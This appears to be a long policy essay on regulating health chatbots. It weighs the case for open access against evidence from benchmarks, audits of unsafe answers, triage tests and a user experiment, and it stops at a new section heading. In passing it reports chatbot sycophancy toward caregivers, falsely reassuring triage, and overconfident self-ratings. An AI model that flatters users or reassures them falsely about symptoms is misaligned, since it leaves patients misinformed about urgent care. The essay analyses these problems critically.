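Licensing laws, device review and referral duties all treat health answers as needing their own rules. Opponents of such rules think a chatbot that discusses blood clots should face the same general law as one that discusses car repairs. They argue that lawmakers who want people to make better health decisions should help them find out more.

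The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argues at length for keeping access open, and the libertarian magazine Reason has published several articles supporting that position. Some doctors and patient advocates also want this, mostly because of what they have seen in clinics.

### Adults and their own bodies

An adult with a swollen calf can look up the symptoms in a textbook, type them into a search engine or ask a cousin who works as a nurse, and decide to do nothing, without anyone checking whether they understood what they read. In Reason's *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the libertarian Cato Institute says any information can lead to poor outcomes, "whether it's pulled from a page or copied from a chatbot". Nobody demands that libraries remove their books on mental health for that reason, and he thinks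 AI should be treated the same way.

A physician draws the same comparison in Doximity's *What Happens When Chatbots Give Medical Advice?*, an essay prompted by the Winters lawsuit. Anyone may take a medical manual off the library shelf and convince themselves they have every disease in it. The essay presents a chatbot as a more effective way to do the same research.

Papercuts' *Lawmakers want to stop ChatGPT from checking that mole*, a newsletter post by a writer with several chronic illnesses, points out that New York's original S7263 would have applied to chatbots but left books and websites legal. Licensing boards also rarely pursue relatives or strangers on forums who give medical opinions. The writer saw more than two dozen specialists as a teenager, most of whom suggested the symptoms were made up. Years later, a stranger's forum post led to a diagnosis of fibromyalgia, a chronic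 pain condition, and to treatment that worked.

Critics call restrictions on health information paternalism, meaning that they override a person's choice for that person's own good. Doctors once commonly hid cancer diagnoses from patients on these grounds. HIFA's *Dr Bot* (2025), a forum note on a book by Charlotte Blease, cites a finding that 96% of patients want their test results immediately, even if the results are bad and a clinician has not yet seen them.

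Patient advocates have heard the argument for caution before. In a comment on e-Patient Dave's blog (2024), Gilles Frydman summed up medicine's attitude in mock rules, the first of which is "It is ALWAYS just too early for patients to have access". Dave deBronkart, who writes the blog, found an investors' chart of AI in healthcare that left the space for what patients do by themselves blank. He thinks nobody can govern these tools wisely while overlooking the people who use them.

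The autonomy argument works well against refusals, but less well as a defense of wrong answers. Someone who asks whether a sore calf could be a clot and gets no answer has less information to base a decision on. A user who is wrongly told it's a strain and stays home has made a free choice, but one based on false information.

### What people would do without the chatbot

The argument for access is that chatbots should be compared with what patients would otherwise have. Robert Wachter, a medical technology expert at the University of California, San Francisco, says in *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot* (Perrone, 2026) that "the alternative often is nothing, or the patient winging it." A chatbot that makes more mistakes than a doctor could still be better than either.

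In *Primary Care Shortages Are Driving Patients to AI*, written for Cato, Gardner and Singer (2026) report that 92 million Americans live in areas short of primary care. They expect the national shortfall to grow from 15,600 primary care physicians to 70,600 by 2038. R Street says a patient spends over two hours to get 20 minutes with a doctor. It also warns against "robophobia", its term for holding AI to a radically different standard from the tired and distracted humans it would be compared with.

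The polls support the access argument for a sizable minority of users. In a March 2026 KFF survey, 19% of people who used AI for health information gave the cost of a visit as a major reason, and 18% the lack of a regular provider, so at most 37% gave either reason. These reasons are more common among people with less money or weaker ties to a doctor. According to Medical Economics (2026), cost was a major reason for 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000. Among users under 30, 38% cited having no regular doctor or being unable to get an appointment.

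People turn to chatbots for reasons besides cost. PBS's *Why so Americans are using AI for health guidance* cites a Gallup poll in which about four in ten users wanted help outside business hours. Roughly two in ten had felt ignored or dismissed by a provider, and a similar share were too embarrassed to talk to a person. In Khaleej Times' *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI*, Lance Stone, a rehabilitation doctor with kidney cancer, says he can't keep asking his oncologist to repeat his good prognosis, but the chatbot will go over it with him a hundred times a day.

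For other users, the chatbot is an alternative to a real appointment. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, found that 59% of those who use AI for health do research with it before seeing a doctor, which is hard to object to. But about 14 million adults reported skipping a visit after using it. The 19% in KFF's survey who turned to AI because of cost represent roughly 16 million adults, a group of similar size that surely overlaps with those who skipped a visit.

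Some of those 14 million had strains and were right to stay at home. Stillson, a family doctor who is building an AI urgent-care service, has seen patients decide not to come in, some rightly and some wrongly. In *AI chatbots and patient safety need physician design* (2026), Stillson concludes that patients won't wait for medicine's approval and that doctors should help design the tools patients use.

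Individual stories don't settle the matter either. Gardner and Singer describe Mark Atwood, who saw specialists for 50 years about an undiagnosed nerve condition until a single conversation with an AI system identified it. Scott Winters' lawsuit describes a case that began similarly but was nearly fatal. The Doximity essay rightly notes that a lawsuit gets into the news, while a user who recognizes a stroke in time and reaches a hospital usually doesn't.

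### Who gains from the restrictions

Gardner and Singer think licensing caused much of the shortage, because it stops nurse practitioners and physician assistants from doing all the work they trained for. They expect the same professions to ask for limits on chatbots in the name of patient safety, and urge lawmakers to be skeptical. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Reason, calls S7263 "shortsighted at best and protectionist at worst". Reason notes that Senator Gonzalez described the package containing the bill as a way to protect workers from their companies' use of AI, and that New York's largest union federation supported it.

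The charge of self-interest has some basis, but a self-interested supporter can still be right about blood clots, and the opposing side has commercial interests too. Gardner and Singer's account of the shortage supports letting nurse practitioners treat more patients at least as well, and a state could do that while still requiring chatbots to meet a safety standard.

### Rules that outlast the errors

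Legislators write rules in response to failures they have heard about. By the time a rule takes effect, companies may have fixed those failures, but the rule stays. Critics also complain that FDA review is too slow for AI. According to Part 6 of the Cato Institute series, a review can take up to a year and cost from a few hundred thousand dollars, for the simplest software on the 510(k) route, to tens of millions, for a complex high-risk device that needs clinical trials.

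The same piece argues that such costs already make products worse, and Gardner and Singer describe the FDA's line as one "between general and useful". The piece claims that OpenAI shaped ChatGPT Health to fit the exclusion for wellness software, and that developers hold back from training general-purpose chatbots for medicine because they fear medical-device rules.

R Street is more concerned about state laws. It counts over 1,100 AI bills introduced in 2025, more than 250 of them related to health, and expects companies to adapt their systems to the strictest rules to avoid liability. One state's legislature could then determine what chatbots tell users across the country. Small developers would struggle most with the compliance costs. Governors have resisted some of these bills. In November 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required accuracy warnings, citing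 its "one-size-fits-all approach" (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*).

Cato's historical example is 3D printing, which the FDA mostly put through its ordinary review. The number of American hospitals with their own printing facilities grew from three in 2010 to 99 in 2016, still under 2% of the total. Cato partly blames regulatory uncertainty for the low share. The example is not very convincing, because that growth is fast and many hospitals may have had little use for a printer.

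The general worry that rules will become outdated is more persuasive, particularly for bans. A law that forbids chatbots to discuss dosing because GPT-4o handled it badly would apply to every later model, however good. A legislature can reduce this problem by giving a rule an expiry date or setting a test that a better model would pass. Supporters of open access would reply that expiry dates are easy to extend and that companies must still pay for the tests.

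### What would remain

All of these writers accept some role for the law. R Street supports policing quackery and would leave real injuries to the courts. Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* accepts FDA oversight of Rejoyn and DaylightRx, two apps whose makers sell them as treatments for diagnosed mental health conditions. It objects only to extending that oversight to wellness chatbots that make no such claim.

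Cato would go further and have the FDA not enforce device rules against general-purpose chatbots whose makers disclose how the models perform and report injuries to the agency. These conditions are a concession that would give officials much of the information they now lack, and the reporting duty could resemble the one device makers already have.

Other safeguards would be voluntary. In Reason's *Jeffrey Singer* (2025), the surgeon argues that insurers, hospitals and private certification boards already have strong reasons to insist on quality. A private body could similarly test each chatbot model and publish the scores. Reason also credits companies with acting unprompted. OpenAI consulted mental health professionals on recognizing distress, and Anthropic works with ThroughLine, which specializes in crisis support. Competition can reward such efforts only if users can tell which chatbot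 is safer, so published scores would be important.

Privacy law is compatible with open access because it limits what a company does with medical records, not what its chatbot may answer. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, leaves a gap because it binds doctors, hospitals and insurers but not the companies that design chatbots, as Perrone explains. R Street supports giving patients a legal right to access, control and share their own medical information, including anything an algorithm infers from it.

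Public education is the measure almost everyone accepts. The AMA's *AI chatbots for health* offers patients ready-made prompts, and OpenNotes' *How to use artificial intelligence (AI) and large language models (LLMs)* teaches them to make sense of their doctors' notes. A coalition of advocates, clinicians and technologists is preparing a Health Chatbot Users' Guide. According to DHInsights, it has so far identified three things to avoid: entering identifying details, calculating doses, and using a chatbot in an emergency. The last rule is sound for crushing chest pain, but it doesn't help the person with the swollen calf, who is asking because they don't know whether it is an emergency.

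R Street's proposals conflict on liability. It wants courts to deal with harm, but it also complains about the threat of lawsuits and suggests that users give special consent before getting personal medical answers without a doctor. It argues that this consent would settle many of the liability questions. If it did, someone in Winters' position might have no claim.

### How much consent is worth

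Consent means little if people can't judge what they are accepting. Perrone describes an Oxford experiment in which users had trouble telling a chatbot's good information from its bad. *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, which concerns consent to medical procedures, warns that patients may click through an AI-assisted process as they do with terms and conditions. A commentary from Bar-Ilan University objects to consent that is merely "a better interface for transferring responsibility to the patient".

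The burden may also fall unevenly. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) points out that models answer worse when a question contains misspellings, so people with little schooling, who are among those that open access is supposed to help, may get worse advice. *Generative AI/LLMs for Plain Language Medical Information* makes an ethical case for access, saying that free, reliable medical information can help those who can't afford prompt care. That case depends largely on the information being reliable.

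Defenders of open access reply that many users are more careful than this suggests. Hugo Campos, who has a potentially lethal heart condition, laughed at the idea that he would believe a wrong answer. "I don't ask it for answers," he told e-Patient Dave (2024) in *Exploring*. He said he uses it to help him think. In the Gallup poll, only 4% of those who use AI for health information strongly trusted its accuracy. Patients can't easily judge their doctors either, though licensing boards do some of that judging for them.

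However, Campos is an unusually expert patient. The 4% figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because millions of people skipped a visit after consulting a tool that very few users strongly trust. People who doubt the tool's answers in general can still act on one when it is convenient.

### Children and other people in someone's care

Autonomy covers risks to oneself, but a parent who asks whether a child's bumped head needs an emergency room, one of the examples in Papercuts, is risking the child's health. A daughter who asks about her father's pills is likewise risking his. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) deals with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, when the user is a caregiver, who may be pleased with an answer that is bad for the patient.

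Parents already make decisions about their children's health with help from books, grandparents and guesswork, and the law lets them. Supporters of open access can reasonably argue that a chatbot that is right more often than the help parents rely on now would make children safer. But that argument is not based on autonomy, so for children, the case for open access rests entirely on whether the answers do more good than harm.

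### Why a chatbot is not quite a library

The library comparison also has a weakness that its supporters sometimes point out themselves. In a New York Times quotation reprinted by Human Progress, deBronkart praised AI by saying that Google gives access to information while AI "gives access to clinical thought". A book doesn't apply its contents to the reader's own case. If chatbots do something closer to a doctor's reasoning, the law's lenient treatment of books is a weaker precedent.

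An ethical critique on the BMJ's blogs argues that Google's AI summaries make it harder for readers to compare sources. An ordinary search shows a hospital page beside a patient forum and a wellness blog, whereas an AI summary gives the reader a single fluent answer. The Doximity essayist, who uses chatbots daily and has almost said good night to one, thinks of Winters as a man "betrayed by a friend".

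A chatbot can also set the topic of a conversation. Chen and colleagues found that the hospital chatbot they studied, not the patient, was usually the first to mention medication or tests. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* warns that an accurate answer can still compromise autonomy if it leaves out some of the options.

Doctors persuade people too, and a patient can more easily ask a chatbot to argue the opposite case, at any hour. Wachter sometimes asks ChatGPT and Gemini the same question and feels more secure when they agree. Another post on the BMJ's blogs suggests letting patients choose how they receive medical information, whether as bare facts or through a discussion of their values. In Plutopia News Network's *Patient Power in the Age of AI*, Campos distinguishes AI that an institution runs from AI that the patient directs. ChatGPT is partly both, since the user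 chooses the questions while OpenAI trains the model and writes its rules.

A chatbot's persuasiveness helps when its advice is right and harms when its advice is wrong, and nobody can make it persuasive only when it is right. Someone with leg symptoms after a flight might easily ignore a leaflet about blood clots. Advice to have the leg examined today is harder to ignore when it comes from a chatbot that knows about the flight, but so is mistaken advice that it can wait until Monday.

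### The swollen calf with no special rule

With no special rule, OpenAI's lawyers would have less reason to weaken ChatGPT's answer. It could tell the user that a clot is possible, ask about breathlessness, urge the user to get examined today, and suggest an urgent-care clinic as a cheaper choice than an emergency room. It could also tell the user that the pain is probably a strain and can wait, since no statute would require it to mention a clot. OpenAI would still have to consider its reputation. It would also have to consider ordinary negligence law, unless the user had already waived any claim through a consent screen.

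How much the user gains depends on what they would have done otherwise. Suppose two people ask ChatGPT about leg symptoms that could mean a clot. One has no insurance and would have waited until the leg got better or much worse. A warning could save that person's life, while false reassurance would often change nothing, though it might also talk them out of seeking care later. The other has a doctor who could see them that afternoon, so a correct warning adds little and false reassurance could be fatal. ChatGPT usually can't tell which person is asking unless it asks whether they can get to a doctor.

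## How safe and useful the answers are

Each of the four positions depends partly on how good the answers are. The case for licensing is stronger if chatbots often mislead people, and the case for open access is stronger if people make better decisions with a chatbot than without one. Both sides can cite striking figures because researchers measure different things. Some give a model a test of medical knowledge. Others ask physicians to judge its replies to common patient questions. A few give the chatbot to members of the public and check what they decide to do. A model can score very well on a test and still leave its users no better at judging whether to see a doctor.

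### Models tested alone

The best-known test of a model by itself is OpenAI's HealthBench. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations in 49 languages and about 48,000 marking points, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The model writes the next reply in each conversation, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marks it against a rubric that covers accuracy, completeness and communication. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's marks agreed with a doctor's about as often as two doctors' marks agreed with each other.

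Scores rose quickly, from 32.0% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, to 59.8% for o3, from 2025, according to a chart from OpenAI. On the hardest conversations, they rose from zero to 31.6%. Replies also lose points for leaving out something useful, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 40% of the answers were wrong. The gap between the two models matters because the largest studies of patients' questions and of people using chatbots tested GPT-4o and other models from 2024.

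GPT-4.1 and o3 also outscored physicians' replies. Part of that lead may come from style, since chatbots write long, thorough replies and a rubric rewards thoroughness. *InclusionMed* (2026), a newer collection of medical tests, notes that reply length can affect automated marking. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* raises the more serious objection that HealthBench deducts points only for unsafe statements a physician anticipated for that particular question, when there are almost unlimited ways to give bad medical advice.

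In April 2026 OpenAI published results from a successor, HealthBench Professional. It has 525 tasks, which OpenAI selected from about 15,000 conversations between clinicians and chatbots. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 48.1. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 when run in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians.

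These are good results, but the people asking the questions were professionals, who know which details to mention. *MDIA* (2026), which tests a diagnostic system on the same tasks, warns of a conflict of interest when the company that provides a benchmark also sells models. It treats the scores as technical evidence, not as a substitute for trials with patients.

The free version of ChatGPT matters most for people who can't afford a doctor. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its free default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, performs about as well as its best models on its own health tests. If that holds outside those tests, poorer users no longer get noticeably worse answers than paying users. OpenAI's September *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still includes HealthBench and adds mental health conversations with simulated users.

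Gounder's *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* reports that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said in September that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". HealthBench supports a narrower claim, that a model can earn more points than a doctor when both reply in writing to a written case. That comparison leaves out the physical examination a doctor would also do, such as looking at the leg in the calf example.

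### Answers to the questions patients ask

The study of unsafe answers, led by the physician Rachel Draelos, used questions closer to what a worried person types. Her team collected 222 questions on internal medicine, women's health and pediatrics that people commonly type into search engines, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" Between September and December 2024, they put each question to four chatbots. Fifteen physicians then judged the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They called an answer problematic if it fell below what a board-certified specialist would write, and unsafe if acting on any part of it could harm the patient.

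Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 21.6% of its answers problematic and 5.0% unsafe. The share of problematic answers was 27.5% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 31.5% for GPT-4o and 43.2% for Llama 3. GPT-4o and Llama 3 each gave unsafe answers about 13% of the time.

The most common fault was failing to ask for a fact that would have changed the answer. Several chatbots suggested giving water to a constipated or congested child without asking the child's age, though water can kill a young infant. GPT-4o described the signs of heartburn in a way that could reassure someone having a heart attack. When a parent asked about a child who had swallowed a penny, it didn't check whether the object might be a button battery, which can be fatal. All four chatbots gave acceptable answers to 80 of the questions, and all four failed on nine, including those about swollen ankles, a racing heart and bleeding in pregnancy.

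Only one physician judged each answer. Draelos and colleagues expect that doctors give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, because they know the patient and have the medical record, but the study did not test doctors for comparison. The chatbots also answered single short questions, with no further conversation. A parent who added that the baby was three weeks old might have received a different answer.

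The paper also estimates that a 5% rate would mean over two million unsafe answers a month in the United States. This estimate is shaky because the team deliberately chose questions that ask for advice, which are the riskiest, so the rate among all health questions is probably lower. The estimate also counts answers that could hurt somebody, and many users will ignore such an answer or never be in the group it endangers.

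An audit in *BMJ Open* used harder questions and found worse results. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated 49.6% of the answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026).

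Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) explains that the team wrote its prompts to push the models toward misinformation or inadvisable treatment. The 49.6% therefore measures how chatbots handle loaded questions on contested subjects, not their error rate on ordinary health questions. The headline *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* is misleading on this point, but the article also breaks down the results. Grok did worst, at 58%, with ChatGPT at 52% and Meta AI at 50%. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer. They refused only two of the 250 questions, so in early 2025 over-refusal was not the main problem on these subjects.

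The audit attributes part of the problem to the models' sources. Chatbots learn from forums and social media as well as research, and the research is usually limited to the 30% to 50% of published studies that are free to read, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026). This would fit the pattern by subject, because people selling diets, supplements and stem-cell treatments publish a lot of free text.

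There is less evidence on newer models. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, from November 2026, put 11 questions about a wrist injury to each of four chatbots. The reviewers found inaccurate or misleading statements in four of Copilot's answers and four of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, but in none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. They found no potentially harmful advice in the 44 answers.

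That is encouraging, but 44 answers are too few to establish safety. When a problem appears zero times in *n* independent tries, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is nearly 7%. Newer chatbots could therefore be no safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in 2024. The questions also covered only one injury, which is rarely an emergency. The study also found that the answers were hard to read. By one standard measure, ChatGPT 5.5 wrote at about an eighth-grade level and Gemini at an eleventh-grade level, while the target for patient leaflets was sixth grade.

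### Telling people how urgently they need care

The research most relevant to the person with the swollen calf is on triage. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls a study by its own researchers the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health. The study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026), tested the product on January 9 to 11, 2026, within days of its launch. The study's log lists the underlying model as a version of GPT-5-mini.

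Researchers wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and gender and sometimes added an obstacle to getting care or a remark that might bias the model. ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four lettered options for each: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency room now. Three physicians had decided the correct answers beforehand.

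The widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies comes from just two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. It chose too low an urgency in 28 of 32 asthma responses and 5 of 32 ketoacidosis responses. In a separate set of textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a torn aorta), it recommended the emergency room all 128 times. Pooling the two sets would lower the failure rate to 17%. Neither percentage is the rate for emergencies in general, because each depends on which conditions the researchers included.

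Among cases with one correct letter, ChatGPT Health chose too much urgency 119 times and too little 43 times. It sent people with harmless conditions to a doctor 65% of the time. This rose to 95% when the message left out test results and vital signs and gave only symptoms and history, which are all most people at home can offer. A peer reviewer, in a report published alongside Ramaswamy's paper, suspected that the training data made the model favor the middle of the scale.

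Two of the 60 cases described swelling in one calf after long-haul travel, one with objective medical data and one with only symptoms and history. For both, the physicians accepted either of the two most urgent answers. ChatGPT Health fell outside that range in only 2 of 384 responses to the twelve scenarios where it applied, so at least 30 of the 32 responses about the calf were acceptable. This is good evidence that it recognized a possible clot. But the accepted range included seeing a doctor within 48 hours, so someone who asked on a Saturday might not be seen until Monday.

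Small additions to the message sometimes changed the result. In borderline cases, a potentially biasing remark raised the share of shifted answers from 3.3% to 13.3%. Race, gender and obstacles to care made no clear difference. ChatGPT Health can display a crisis banner when a user mentions suicide, but the banner appeared inconsistently. In one scenario, where the user had suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, it appeared in all 16 versions without lab results and vital signs, and in none of the 16 versions with them. Across seven such scenarios, it appeared in 41 of 224 responses.

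The written answers may still have urged those users to get help, but referral laws like California's depend on a company's software recognizing the danger every time. An inspector who tested only the versions without measurements could have concluded that the banner worked for that scenario.

#### Running the test again

An OpenAI spokesperson objected in Pulse, a publication for British doctors, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The messages did have an odd format, telling the model to use only the information provided and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

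Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much this mattered. They ran the same 60 cases on six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They didn't test ChatGPT Health itself. They also rewrote each case in a patient's words, and a physician checked the rewrites. The emergencies in the last column are the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

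| Message | Form of answer | Acceptable urgency, all cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original, without the exam instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's words | One letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

The replies behind the 50% figure were fairly sensible, even though the figure looks alarming. A typical answer told the diabetic patient to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or unavailable. The scale has no letter for this combination of advice, so the graders, which were also AI models, graded it as "within 24 to 48 hours". When the researchers asked for one letter, the same models chose the emergency room for that patient every time.

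The format can also distort results in the other direction. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 of its free-text answers and in none of its 25 multiple-choice answers.

The format doesn't explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors, though. One asthma case included raised carbon dioxide and low oxygen, which pointed to failing breathing. ChatGPT Health advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 versions, often because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The six newer models got the same case in the original format and chose the emergency room in every run. The most likely explanation is that the model behind ChatGPT Health in January was weaker. Without those measurements, the newer models mostly chose the slower option too, and the physician who reviewed their answers did not think an immediate trip to the emergency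 room was the only defensible advice.

The main weakness of both studies is that they stop after one message. About 60% of the newer models' free-text replies gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% asked a direct question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want future tests to include scripted patient replies, so that the model can ask about breathlessness and then finish its advice. A regulator that sets a pass mark for triage, as the FDA is considering, would also have to specify the test format in advance, or companies could choose the one in which their model does best.

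Asking a chatbot how sure it is doesn't help much either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gave chatbots long messages describing mental health problems and had them rate their own confidence. The chatbots reported high confidence about 96% of the time, including in all 23 cases where they underrated an emergency. A rule requiring chatbots to display their confidence would have given no warning in those 23 cases.

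### What people do with the answers

The strongest evidence on users is a randomized experiment from Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They had to choose among five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers beforehand.

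The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew.

People who used a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than the control group. About 43% of all choices in the experiment were correct, and people in every group tended to underestimate the urgency. The control group had about 1.8 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, and was also more likely to identify the serious conditions that doctors most want to rule out.

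The models knew much more than their users got out of them:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant lists one at the end | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Part of the loss occurred because users left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that the first message was incomplete in 16, and in seven of those the user supplied more symptoms later. Another part occurred because users had to choose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking the right ones.

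Wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

The experiment has limits. The participants weren't ill, so they didn't feel the pain or fear that might lead a real patient to describe a symptom more fully or take a warning more seriously. The scenarios covered common conditions, but a chatbot may help someone with a rare disease more than a search engine would. All three models are also long out of date. Even without users, they chose the right level of care only 56% of the time on average, so people using them were unlikely to do very well.

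Newer models should give better advice, but people won't necessarily use it better. Bean and colleagues found that a model's scores on medical exam questions were a poor guide to how well people did when using it. Simulated patients, which were software standing in for the participants, were also a poor guide. They named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their scores on that task had no relationship to those of real people. This is a reason for caution about the simulated mental health conversations that OpenAI uses to test GPT-6 Astra.

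Newer models seem to have improved at the step where people lost the most information. The chatbots that Draelos and colleagues tested in 2024 nearly always answered without first asking anything. In the 2026 triage experiment, more than a third of free-text answers contained a question. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different kinds of messages. Only a new experiment with real people could show whether the questions help.

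### Better than a search engine, or than nothing

The Oxford experiment complicates the arguments for both open access and restriction. Defenders of open access say that a flawed chatbot can be better than the patient's real alternative. But for people who could search the web, chatbots in 2024 did not improve the most important decision, which is when to seek care. They did not worsen it either, so a law that pushed those participants from ChatGPT back to a search engine would not have improved their choices.

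The experiment didn't test Robert Wachter's point that the alternative to a chatbot is often no help at all, because no group went without help and everyone taking part had internet access. To test his claim, researchers would have to offer a chatbot to some people who can't easily see a doctor but not to others, and compare how many in each group later needed emergency treatment. The randomized experiment at a Chinese hospital involved real patients, but all of them already had an appointment, so it can't show whether a chatbot helps people decide to make one.

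Most of the familiar evidence that chatbots help is individual stories. Draelos and colleagues list several from the news and social media, including a boy whose spinal cord disorder ChatGPT reportedly helped identify and a man with dangerous muscle breakdown whom it told to go to the emergency room. They also list cases in which ChatGPT mistook shingles for ringworm and falsely reassured an elderly man who was having a transient ischemic attack, a brief stroke-like episode that can precede a full stroke.

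These stories prove that chatbots can both help and harm, but they can't show which happens more often.

### Why known injuries don't give a rate of harm

In the best-known medical case report, published in 2025, a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet replaced his table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. About three months later he was in the hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had recommended eating bromide or had named it as a substitute for chloride in some other use, such as cleaning.

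The lawsuits over blood clots, overdoses and epilepsy drugs include more of the chatbot conversations, but their claims remain allegations. Even if every claim is true, counting them would not measure how dangerous chatbots are.

The rate of injury is the number of people hurt divided by the number who asked a similar question. The number hurt is unknown because most injuries probably never come to light. Draelos and colleagues point out that after a catastrophe, nobody is likely to search the patient's chat history. Suppose that doctors and lawyers have documented 20 serious injuries. The true total is 200 if one injury in ten becomes known and 200,000 if only one in 10,000 does, and there is no way to tell from the 20 cases which is closer.

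The number of people who asked is almost as uncertain. OpenAI's weekly count of health users includes people planning workouts, who face far less risk than people with chest pain. A regulator would need to know how many other users described symptoms like Winters' and what happened to them.

Even a reliable injury rate would need a comparison, because some people with clots stay at home whether or not they ask anyone for advice. The comparison should count only the additional injuries the chatbot causes and subtract those it prevents. A case report can't supply this comparison, but it can reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to test. Before the bromide case, few people writing a medical benchmark would have included a question about replacing table salt.

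### The questions that carry most of the risk

The evidence doesn't support a single error rate for health chatbots, but the failures do cluster.

Chatbot answers are riskier when symptoms are still developing than in obvious emergencies. In the triage test, ChatGPT Health handled strokes and severe allergic reactions perfectly but had trouble with an asthma patient who could still talk. The danger in such cases depends on how the illness will progress, which one message often doesn't reveal. Winters describes a similar problem in his suit, where the symptoms were spread over several weeks.

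Questions that leave out an important fact are also dangerous, especially when the user doesn't know it matters. A baby's age, the stage of a pregnancy, kidney disease or another drug can make ordinary advice harmful. Eating more potassium may help someone with high blood pressure, but it can stop the heart of someone whose kidneys are failing. Questions can also be dangerous when the user has already settled on a diagnosis. When asked about sciatica in pregnancy, GPT-4o gave tips for back pain and didn't consider early labor.

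Doses and changes of medication probably belong on this list too, though for a different reason. The studies here provide little evidence of how often chatbots get them wrong, but the possible harm is serious enough to justify caution before anyone has a good estimate of the error rate. The epilepsy suit and the overdose suit both involve drugs, and a user who follows a bad dosing schedule at home has no pharmacist or nurse to catch the mistake.

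Chatbots give many wrong answers about nutrition, supplements and stem cells, at least when the question is loaded. Bad diet advice usually causes harm slowly, which leaves more time to correct it, but the bromide case is an exception. General explanations of well-studied diseases carry the least risk. When symptoms are harmless, the more common error is sending people to the doctor unnecessarily.

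How a chatbot responds to a swollen calf may depend on what the user mentions. A flight and swelling in one leg are textbook signs of a blood clot, and ChatGPT Health nearly always recognized that a doctor should see such a case within two days. A user who writes only "calf cramp, how do I stretch it?" has left out both clues and assumed the problem is a cramp, so whether they get a warning depends on whether the chatbot asks about other symptoms and recent events.

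## What warnings, cautious answers and refusals do to people's choices

Whether a chatbot's health advice helps or harms people depends on whether they follow it. If a warning sends a user with a swollen calf to a clinic, for example, a wrong answer does little harm. Some states require such warnings, and companies also add cautions and refusals. Researchers have often counted these measures but rarely checked whether they change what people do. The main exception is a large experiment with real patients in China.

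### How often chatbots warn or refer

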